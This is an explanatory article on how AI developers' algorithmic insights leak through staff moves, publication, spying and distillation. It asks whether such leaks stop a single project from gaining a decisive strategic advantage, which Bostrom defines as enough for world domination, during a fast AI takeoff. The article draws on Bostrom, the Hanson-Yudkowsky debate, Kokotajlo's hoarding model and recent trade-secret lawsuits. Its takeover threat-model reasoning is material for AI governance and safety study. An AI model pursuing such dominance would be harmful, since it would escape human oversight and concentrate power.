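# How algorithmic insights leak between AI developers, and whether leakage stops any of them from keeping a lead

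## What leaks, and why it bears on who leads in AI

Companies that develop AI improve their models partly by spending more on chips and data and partly by finding better methods. A rival may not be able to match the spending, but it can often learn the methods. Researchers change employers and talk to friends at other companies, developers publish papers and release models that outsiders can study, and spies steal documents. Since at least 2008, economists and AI theorists have argued over whether these leaks keep the leading developers close together or whether one of them could gain a permanent lead. The question matters most if AI systems come to do much of the research that improves AI, because progress might then speed up so much that a lead of a few months would be a far greater advantage than it is today.

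### Compute, data and algorithms

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. During training, a program feeds the model batches of examples, usually text, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model's predictions improve slightly. Training has three inputs. Compute is the processing power that the developer's chips supply. Data is the material the model trains on. Algorithms are the methods for designing the model, adjusting the weights, and choosing and cleaning the data.

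Researchers combine compute and algorithms in one measure, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the calculations, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying any chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Frontier developers were also raising their training compute about fivefold a year, so their effective compute grew more than tenfold a year.

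These growth rates are uncertain. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and that figure includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Data may account for much of the gain, and data doesn't leak the way methods do. An engineer can explain a trick for filtering web text over lunch, but can't pass on a collection of expert-written training examples that way. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data.

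### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both the idea and the practical work of implementing it. It excludes chips, raw datasets and model weights, so a new way of cleaning data counts as an insight but the cleaned dataset does not. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

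Algorithmic insights differ in the stage at which a developer uses them. Some improve a model before or during its main training. A well-known example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Earlier designs read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer instead uses an operation called attention to compare the words of a passage directly with one another, which chips that do many calculations in parallel can do very fast.

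Post-training insights improve a model after that main stage, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Inference insights improve how a finished model is used. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next several words and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write each word.

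### Why some insights escape more easily than others

How easily an insight leaks depends partly on its size. One that fits into a few sentences can leave a company in one person's memory, but a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief has to copy the files or recruit several of the people who built it. Leakage also depends on how many people need the insight. A small team can keep a secret that engineers and operations staff across the company do not need, but many techniques are useless until those people have them. Storing an insight in several places gives a spy more ways to get it. A single training recipe may be in source code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so a spy can break into a server, steal the document or talk to an inventor. Finally, outsiders can infer some insights by using a model. Anyone who used the first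 "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could tell roughly what their developers had done, whereas a subtle adjustment to the training process may leave no visible trace.

An insight's value to whoever obtains it also depends on its transferability, meaning how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks, and on its shelf life. An insight loses its value when a better method replaces it or when rivals find the same thing through their own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the advantage can last anywhere from weeks to years.

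A developer cannot count on its best ideas being too complicated to repeat. Nearly every developer of language models has built on attention, yet its core calculation takes only a few lines of code. Experts at RAND's workshop in May 2025 said that an insight of this sort could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, though the workshop gathered the judgments of twenty people and measured no actual leaks. Someone who heard about attention before its success would also have had to pick it out from many other ideas that sounded just as promising.

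### Stealing an insight and stealing a model

A thief who copies a model's weights has a working system at once. It can run the model and adapt it without doing any research. But it has only that model, and the model ages. (The weights may also give away some of the methods behind them, so the two kinds of theft overlap.)

A thief who obtains an algorithmic insight learns a better way to build its next model and the ones after that, but gets no finished model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival that learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The rival could have made all its later language models much more usable.

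This advantage depends on what the thief already has. A training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though a poorly equipped thief might sell it to someone better placed. Some insights also help a well-resourced recipient more than a poor one. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, an older design needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same result at a small training scale, and 26 times as much at a scale thirty times larger.

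Good methods made up for some of the chips that the Chinese developer DeepSeek lacked, but it still needed a great many. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, though by public accounts they were trained with around a tenth of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit algorithmic innovations with at least part of that. The company's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

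### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the usual name for a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, typically because AI systems do much of the AI research and the better systems they produce do more and better research. The term doesn't imply a particular speed, and writers picture anything from weeks to decades.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one project could come out of a takeoff with what he called a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A company could earn most of the AI industry's profits for years and still fall far short of that.

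Bostrom argues that a leading project's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends on how its lead compares with the length of takeoff. A project with a six-month lead would finish a one-month takeoff before the runner-up began, but would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff alongside it. In past technology races the gap was typically a few months to a few years, so on Bostrom's account a fast takeoff makes a decisive advantage much more likely. Even a rival that starts takeoff before the leader finishes may be far behind, because the leader is by then improving faster.

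Bostrom named both the speed of takeoff and the diffusion of ideas as factors in the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Leaks narrow that gap by letting the runner-up start closer behind, and they may also give it the leader's discoveries during the takeoff.

### The claim that leaks keep developers level

The equalizing claim is that insights spread so readily among developers that none can get far ahead of the others, even during takeoff. Much of it goes back to a debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson (2008) gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10 percent.

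Yudkowsky's case rested partly on the difficulty of sharing knowledge and code improvements between AI systems. In an essay that December, he argued that two programs with different designs cannot read each other's stored knowledge, and that a change that improves one program's code will rarely fit the other's. An AI that could rewrite itself would find it far easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvements to an AI with a different design, so its improvements would stay with it and compound. He allowed that abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm, would be easier to trade, but he thought that only a few algorithms ever came into general use.

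Hanson replied with an argument from the history of technology. New inventions appear in many incompatible designs and then settle on a few standard ones, because people who share standards can share improvements, and those who keep to their own designs fall behind. He expected AI to follow the same path, and thought that ordinary leaks of information, together with shared sources, would limit how unequal developers became. He also believed that pioneers' advantages had been shrinking for a long time. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson held that early farmers who invaded places such as Europe and Bali supplied only 20 to 50 percent of the later population, because the locals copied their techniques fast enough to survive. Western Europe's industrial revolution raised its share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

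The number of descendants is an odd measure of power, and Hanson granted that Europe had gained more in income. He also granted that a country leading in AI might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He claimed only that nobody would take over the world outright, which is much weaker than claiming that everyone would stay level.

On the narrower question of standards, events have favored Hanson. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, from companies in different countries, yet the same Epoch AI author says their algorithms do not look very different. An improvement to one lab's transformer has a fair chance of working in another's. But Hanson did not foresee how this would come about. He expected copies of human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical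 design. The convergence also does not fully answer Yudkowsky's worry, because he was writing about improvements that an AI makes to itself, and the leaks of recent years have been between human researchers.

In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the economic case for the claim. He argued that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is large enough to outweigh its size. The group will also usually sell or license its technology, because wider use earns more money. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same reasoning, a developer with $100 billion would need something like a 100-fold jump. One commenter objected that Christiano set the bar too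 high, because a project could win by dominating a small but crucial part of the economy, such as the armed forces.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by AI Impacts in 2019, disputes an argument that its author, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had often heard for why no AI project could keep a decisive lead. According to that argument, growth would be continuous and spread among many projects through "a combination of trade and technology stealing", and coalitions would form against any front-runner. Kokotajlo counters with a model of a leader that hoards its discoveries.

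Trade and coalitions could restrain a leader even if nothing leaked. For leaks to restrain a leader, an insight has to get out of the company that found it, a rival has to be able to reproduce it, and the rival has to do so before the leader has moved on.

Any of the three can fail on its own. A training trick that leaves no outward sign may stay secret as long as the few people who know it don't leave or talk. Getting hold of an insight may also not be enough. Bostrom thought that even a rival watching the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's approach. A reader in the KatjaGrace discussion asked why a rival that had the leader's code could not simply run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take time to accept that its own approach was losing.

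Takeoff puts the most strain on the timing condition. The diffusion lag is the time between one developer's first use of an insight and a rival's first use of it. Suppose the lag is six months. If the leader needs two years to find its next equally important insight, the rival catches up after six months and stays level for the other 18. If takeoff cuts the two years to six weeks, the leader has found four more insights by the time the rival has the first one working.

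## How leakage changes the size of a lead

A developer can be ahead in two senses. Its idea lead is the useful insights it has that its rival lacks. Its calendar lead is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current position. The two rise and fall together when progress is steady, but when progress speeds up, the idea lead can grow while the calendar lead shrinks. Kokotajlo later pointed out that he had confused the two in his 2019 argument for a lasting lead.

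### A leader that hoards

Kokotajlo imagined several projects, each finding insights at its own rate. A project can publish an insight or hoard it, which means using it only in-house. Every project can use all the public insights plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most insights available.

Suppose the leader finds 12 insights a month, each of nine rivals finds 10, and everyone publishes half. The public pool then grows by 51 a month. The leader gains those 51 plus the 6 it hoards, and each rival gains the 51 plus the 5 it hoards. The leader therefore moves one insight further ahead of every rival each month, even though the rivals together find 90 insights to its 12. Their larger total doesn't close the gap, because they hoard from one another too. This was Kokotajlo's answer to the argument that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world. He added that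 a project with more insights probably finds new ones faster, which would widen the gap.

To judge how large a lead a project would need for a decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo used Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that in the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between four months and three years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and he put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

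Nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its early machinery from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo's explanation was that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does, and that Britain had to keep its secrets for decades, whereas an AI project would need to keep its own for only a few years.

Kokotajlo also claimed that leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with everything else. People would still gossip and change jobs at a human pace, in similar companies and over a similar internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. He wasn't very confident of this claim, since AI might make spying easier or harder.

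In the scenario he sketched, a leader starts takeoff a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut that to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. (At his own speed-up it would be 5 to 50.)

### Why a speed-up shrinks the calendar lead

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew his earlier argument in January 2021. He had assumed that a leader who was three years ahead at the start of takeoff and guarded its secrets well would still be about three years ahead once everything was moving much faster.

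Suppose the leader has 300 units of ideas that a follower lacks. A follower that gains 100 units a year needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 1,000 units a year, it needs 0.3 years, or less than four months. The leader's lead in calendar time has shrunk by nine tenths, even though no ideas have leaked.

When progress is faster, a project needs fewer years of lead for a decisive advantage, but the leader is no closer to having one. At 100 units a year, a thirty-year lead is 3,000 units. When progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead is enough, but three years of progress is still 3,000 units. So a leader that is 300 units ahead has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up. In the original argument, the required lead fell from thirty years to three, but the leader's own lead stayed at three years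 instead of shrinking to 0.3.

How far the calendar lead falls depends on how much progress the developers share. If every project hoards everything, Kokotajlo wrote, the leader and the follower are like two identical cars accelerating up the same highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, most of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Its lead in distance grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. If the leader's hoard of private ideas grows from 300 to 330 units while the follower's pace rises from 100 to 1,000 units a year, a three-year lead falls to four months. A leaked insight works like a published one here, so a leader that leaks a lot is close to the case with the wind.

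Kokotajlo therefore thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. He concluded that spreading takeoff across many projects makes a decisive advantage less likely. But he thought a single company would probably gain one if takeoff lasted several years and the company began with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research. When a commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the idea lead rather than the calendar lead, he answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

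### What a fixed lag allows

A short calendar lead can mean an enormous difference in capability. Suppose every insight the leader finds reaches a capable follower after a fixed diffusion lag, τ. The follower will have all of the leader's current insights after τ, so if the two have equal compute, the calendar lead cannot exceed τ, however fast progress is.

Let G be the factor by which better algorithms multiply effective compute each year. The leader has τ years of improvements that the follower lacks, so with the same number of chips, its effective compute is G^τ times the follower's. With G = 3 and a lag of six months, that ratio is 3^0.5, or about 1.7. The follower could make up the difference with about 1.7 times as many chips.

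If progress then runs ten times faster, the leader makes as much progress in six months as it would in five years at today's pace. The calendar lead is still at most six months, but the gap in effective compute is a factor of 3^5, or 243. That factor returns to 1.7 only if the lag also shrinks tenfold, to about 18 days. Even a lag of two months would leave a sixfold gap.

A higher G makes the gap much larger. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no gain to 50-fold.

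| Yearly gain at today's pace | Gap today, six-month lag | Gap at ten times the pace, six-month lag | Gap at ten times the pace, two-month lag | Gap at ten times the pace, 18-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 243 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 7,776 | 20 | 2.4 |

Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so a model with 243 times the effective compute is not 243 times as capable. On their average fit, a 1.7-fold gap in compute corresponds to about 0.09 points, less than the 0.14 that separates OpenAI's o3 from GPT-5. A 243-fold gap corresponds to about 0.9 points, close to the 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They estimated that fit from three families of four models each, so it may not hold over so wide a range. If it does, a follower six months behind in a tenfold takeoff would have something like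 GPT-4 when the leader had something like GPT-5.

### Whether copying speeds up when there is more to copy

The formula G^τ is older than modern AI. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why educated farmers adopt new techniques sooner than others. They first assumed that the technology in use is the best technology of a fixed number of years ago, which gives the same exponential gap. But they found this assumption unreasonable because it makes the delay independent of how profitable the unadopted techniques are.

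They therefore proposed an alternative in which users close a constant proportion of the gap each year. If the best technology grows at a continuous rate λ and users close the gap at a rate φ, the best technology settles at 1 + λ/φ times the level in use. This ratio grows roughly in proportion to the speed of progress, whereas under a fixed lag it grows exponentially. If φ is set so that the ratio is about 1.7 at today's threefold yearly gain, a tenfold speed-up raises it to about 8.3, compared with 243 under a fixed lag.

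The size of a takeoff lead depends heavily on whether followers copy faster when there is more to copy. They may well do so, since a wider gap makes each copied insight more valuable and justifies assigning more engineers to copying. But the proportional rule requires the follower's technology to improve ten times as fast as before with no change in its ability to copy. Engineers who can test only a limited number of changes a month would fall behind that pace unless AI systems helped them.

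The economist Li Gan applies a similar rule to rival AI programs in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Suppose the gap is 30 units, and the follower gains 1 unit a month from its own research and 4 from copying. If the leader keeps moving and the gap stays at 30, the follower covers 30 units in six months. If the leader stops, copying adds less each month as the gap shrinks, falling to 2 units a month when 15 remain, and the follower takes about twelve months to catch up.

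The calendar lead can exceed the apparent lag if the follower only ever copies part of what it lacks. Gan takes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. With those figures, diffusion has to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. These percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions, not from measurements of copying.

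### Unequal compute and slow absorption

The calendar lead can also exceed τ when the follower has fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a six-month lag in algorithms has about a seventeenth of the leader's effective compute.

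Suppose both developers' compute grows fivefold a year and their algorithms improve threefold a year. A follower with equal compute would reach the leader's present effective compute in about two and a half months, less than the six-month lag in algorithms, because its compute also grows in the meantime. A follower with a tenth of the compute would need more than a year, and would be ten months behind even if every algorithm leaked instantly.

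G^τ is also accurate only if the follower gets the full benefit of an insight at once, and the follower may have to train a new model first. Epoch AI supposes a training run of three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Adding three months to a six-month lag raises the gap from 1.7 to 2.3 at today's pace, and from 243 to about 3,800 at ten times the pace. Faster progress might shorten training runs too, but not a run that needs a fixed amount of computation on a fixed set of chips.

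Other departures from these assumptions favor the follower. It may rediscover an insight before it leaks, and it will have some insights that the leader lacks.

### Christiano's objections to hoarding

Kokotajlo's model assumes that secrecy costs a project nothing. In the comments on the 2019 post, Christiano objected that a project refusing to sell its technology gives up income. Companies already pay to use one another's private innovations, and the sellers spend the proceeds on more research. A project that kept its innovations to itself could buy fewer chips than rivals that traded and reinvested. Christiano thought this would hold even if every innovation were public, because any project needs physical capital that others own.

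Kokotajlo answered that a leader would have to hold out for only a few years. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense, and he expected investors to be at least as patient with a project that looked close to human-level AI. But he came to see the force of Christiano's point in a fast-growing economy, where backers who could afford the leading project one year might be far poorer than its competitors' backers the next.

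Kokotajlo then suggested that a government could tax an economy booming on public AI and spend the revenue on a project that kept all its discoveries to itself. Christiano objected less to this, writing that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo suggested that they may have been talking past each other, because he was picturing a company that gained control of its government through lobbying and activism, not one that fought it.

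Another commenter pointed out that a company can sell a product while keeping the methods behind it secret. Google sells advertising on its search engine without disclosing how the search algorithm works. AI developers have since done the same, charging for access to models while keeping many of their training methods private. This removes much of the cost Christiano had in mind, but not all of it, because customers can learn something from the products they use.

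The same dispute arises over countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the possibility that, once AI can do all human work, larger economies will grow faster than smaller ones, so an early lead will keep widening. Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. A country with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest on its own, but only if it stopped them from copying its technology.

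That would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies, and Forethought doubts that a country as loosely coordinated as the United States would do it. A single company could refuse such sales more easily, so copying threatens its lead less. But a company is much smaller than a country, so it would need a monopoly on the best AI and would then have to build up more factories and machines than the rest of the world owns before the monopoly ended. Forethought thinks this is unlikely but not absurd.

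Christiano's other main objection was that rare insights do not drive most AI progress. He gave more weight to compute, energy, data and ordinary software. If he is right, a hoard of insights is worth less than Kokotajlo supposed, and so is a leak. Kokotajlo replied that the project with the most compute might then pull ahead instead. Christiano thought that to have more compute than everyone else together, a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and that something so large would be a coalition of states. (Kokotajlo had meant only more than any other single project.)

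Recent evidence on this point favors Christiano at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own efficiency. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. The top models' training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress raised effective compute 7.5-fold, or about threefold a year.

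Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences in method away from the frontier, where some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Secret insights don't explain all of this gap. The developer effects also include better datasets, and one company's models could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. The study also covers a period when compute was growing extremely fast. If AI systems sped up algorithmic research while chip factories could not keep pace, insights would account for more of the progress than they did in these years.

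### Leaks that run in both directions

Insights also flow from followers to the leader, which reads their papers, studies their open models and hires their researchers. Arguments that leaks will keep developers level tend to overlook this. Epoch AI gives this two-way flow as the main reason to doubt that copying can save a developer with little compute. If a trick helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Leaks narrow the lead only to the extent that they help the follower more than the leader.

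In his exchange with Christiano, Kokotajlo went further and argued that if many projects formed a coalition to outpace the leader, secrets would flow mostly toward the leader, because a coalition has more people who might leak or sell them than one company does. Christiano asked why spying should be so much easier in one direction. Today's smaller developers often publish their methods and release their models openly, so the leader can copy many of their insights without spying.

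A developer with worse algorithms can gain a great deal from a leak, while the leader already has most of what the follower knows. Copying can therefore bring the follower's algorithms close to the leader's, which removes the factor G^τ but leaves the tenfold difference in chips. Followers also still need to do their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could take finished methods from others. The leader also gains more from methods like the transformer, whose savings grow with scale.

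Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, favors the follower more clearly, since a leader gains little from the outputs of a weaker model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. To make up the rest with better methods, the follower would need more efficient algorithms than the leader's and would have to keep them from leaking.

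## Staff moves and informal talk in San Francisco

The easiest way for a developer to learn a rival's methods is to hire someone who has used them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all employ researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, so researchers can change employers without moving house and have dinner with friends from the other companies. Job moves and conversations can both spread methods without anyone stealing a file, and California law does little to prevent either.

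### What a departing researcher takes along

Researchers who leave a lab take the ideas they remember. They also remember what failed, which may be worth more. Most changes tried on a language model bring no gain, and some that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Suppose a lab tests forty changes at $500,000 each and keeps two. A rival with the same list of candidates would spend $20 million to find those two, but only $1 million to check them if it hired someone who remembered the results. Papers seldom provide this knowledge because few researchers write up their failures.

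Skill with large training runs is harder to put into words. A run may occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and the engineers watching it must judge whether a sudden jump in the error is harmless or a sign that the run is going wrong. They learn this mostly by working on such runs, which few employers can afford.

One person rarely has all the expertise needed to apply an algorithmic idea. Alessio Fanelli, an investor who co-hosts the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, told Schneider and Hauser (2024), in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, that a developer needs experts in algorithms, systems engineering and the hardware itself. He added that even OpenAI might employ people with unusual ideas who lack the colleagues to put them to use. A single recruit may therefore bring an idea that the new employer can't use, while a group that moves together can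 bring much more.

What researchers know about their old lab's methods also starts to go out of date the day they leave, because they don't hear about its later findings unless former colleagues tell them.

### What the law lets them take

American law allows departing employees to use their general skill, including skill they learned on the job, but not to use or disclose trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret, roughly, as information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others don't know it and couldn't easily find it out. Knowing how to keep a large training run stable is mostly skill, while the exact settings for an unreleased model are probably a secret. Much of what an AI researcher knows falls between the two. A record of failed experiments can also be a trade secret, but its owner would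 struggle to prove that someone had used it, because deciding not to run an experiment produces no evidence.

Under a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to work for any competitor for, say, a year after leaving, and the employer needs to prove only that the employee took such a job. California has voided these clauses since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. Courts in some states block a move on the theory that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee will inevitably disclose secrets. California's courts reject that theory, and the federal act bars judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

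Most other American states enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the ban before it took effect, and the agency stopped defending it a year later. English courts also enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was holding some researchers there to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

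A non-compete imposes a fixed delay, so it protects the old employer more when progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a five-week delay would protect the employer about as much as a one-year delay does now. In California, a researcher may need to give only two weeks' notice, or none.

### Founders who leave and companies that buy talent

A group that leaves to found a company takes more knowledge with it than any one recruit could, and Mistral and Anthropic show how much that can help a new developer. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked at Meta, where they helped develop the LLaMA language model. Five months after its founding in spring 2023, the French company released a model that beat a version of Meta's Llama 2 nearly twice its size. The founders had clearly kept what they learned at Meta, and Fanelli thought they also had some knowledge of their own.

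Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Fanelli thought their early models matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, and took this as a sign of how quickly a gap opens once people leave. Anthropic closed that gap in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, a year after GPT-4 came out, and has been one of the leading developers since. The founders had left too early to learn at OpenAI how it built GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. To match that model, Anthropic needed its own research, later recruits and a great deal of money.

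Meta tried to buy this kind of knowledge in 2025. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users that April, it spent the summer recruiting researchers from its rivals for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of the unit. In a June memo to staff, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven recruits who had worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including some who had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Some recruits soon left, and at least two went back to OpenAI.

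The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said it had rebuilt its training methods and could now match Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. The industry's compute efficiency improves an estimated three- to sixfold in a year, so Meta's gain seems to have been about two to three times the industry's. One would expect this if its recruits brought methods it lacked.

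The comparison is rough because Meta published the figure itself, Llama 4 Maverick was a weak starting point, and better data may account for part of the gain. Meta was also spending far more on chips. Muse Spark still ranked behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On this evidence, a wealthy developer can get most of the way back to the frontier in under a year by hiring on a huge scale.

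### Lawsuits over departing staff

Developers in California cannot forbid staff from leaving for a competitor, but they can sue over trade secrets the staff take with them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to such suits because they are competing for AI engineers and other legal protections for AI technology are weak.

The most important legal test so far has gone against the company that lost the staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code related to xAI's Grok chatbot (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had accused eight former employees of misconduct but not OpenAI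 itself (Engadget, *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*). xAI alleged that two of them stole source code while already talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but not that the recruiter told them to.

xAI then asked for six months to look for evidence. Lin refused, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) gives her reason: xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued. It filed a new version, which added that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss work he had done in his old job. Lin dismissed that one too, on June 15, and did not allow another. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes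 for OpenAI* (2026), the ruling is that xAI had at most described the passive receipt of information, which the federal act does not count as misappropriation. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs.

Lin ruled on xAI's complaint alone, and nobody searched OpenAI's files, so some of xAI's methods may still have reached OpenAI. If the ruling survives the appeal, it will be hard to successfully sue an AI developer that hires eight of a rival's researchers and only listens when they talk. The company that lost the researchers would need evidence from inside the developer before a court would let it search there for more.

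xAI had more success against one person. In a separate suit against an engineer whom OpenAI was recruiting, the court temporarily barred him in September 2025 from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor. That had the effect of a short non-compete, but xAI had to accuse him of copying files to get it.

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, over consumer hardware, not AI models. Apple says that a former engineer kept a company laptop, found a flaw in the login system and downloaded dozens of confidential files after he had joined OpenAI. It also accuses OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple executive, of asking job candidates to bring batteries, circuit boards and product samples to interviews (Tilo 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and in August Apple named at least 11 more of them who it believed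 had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple wants to stop people from leaving.

Unlike xAI's suit, this one accuses OpenAI's own managers, and it has already had some effect. At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI to stop using the disputed information (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). He called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets a "huge ask". OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026) and agreed to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade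 Secrets*, 2026).

Staff had also moved from OpenAI to Apple. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI said that a former employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about OpenAI's devices to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for this. On November 27 OpenAI countersued. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) describes the suit as alleging that Apple "sets up departing employees" to face accusations of theft. Both sides were still filing papers at the end of November.

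### What courts can and cannot stop

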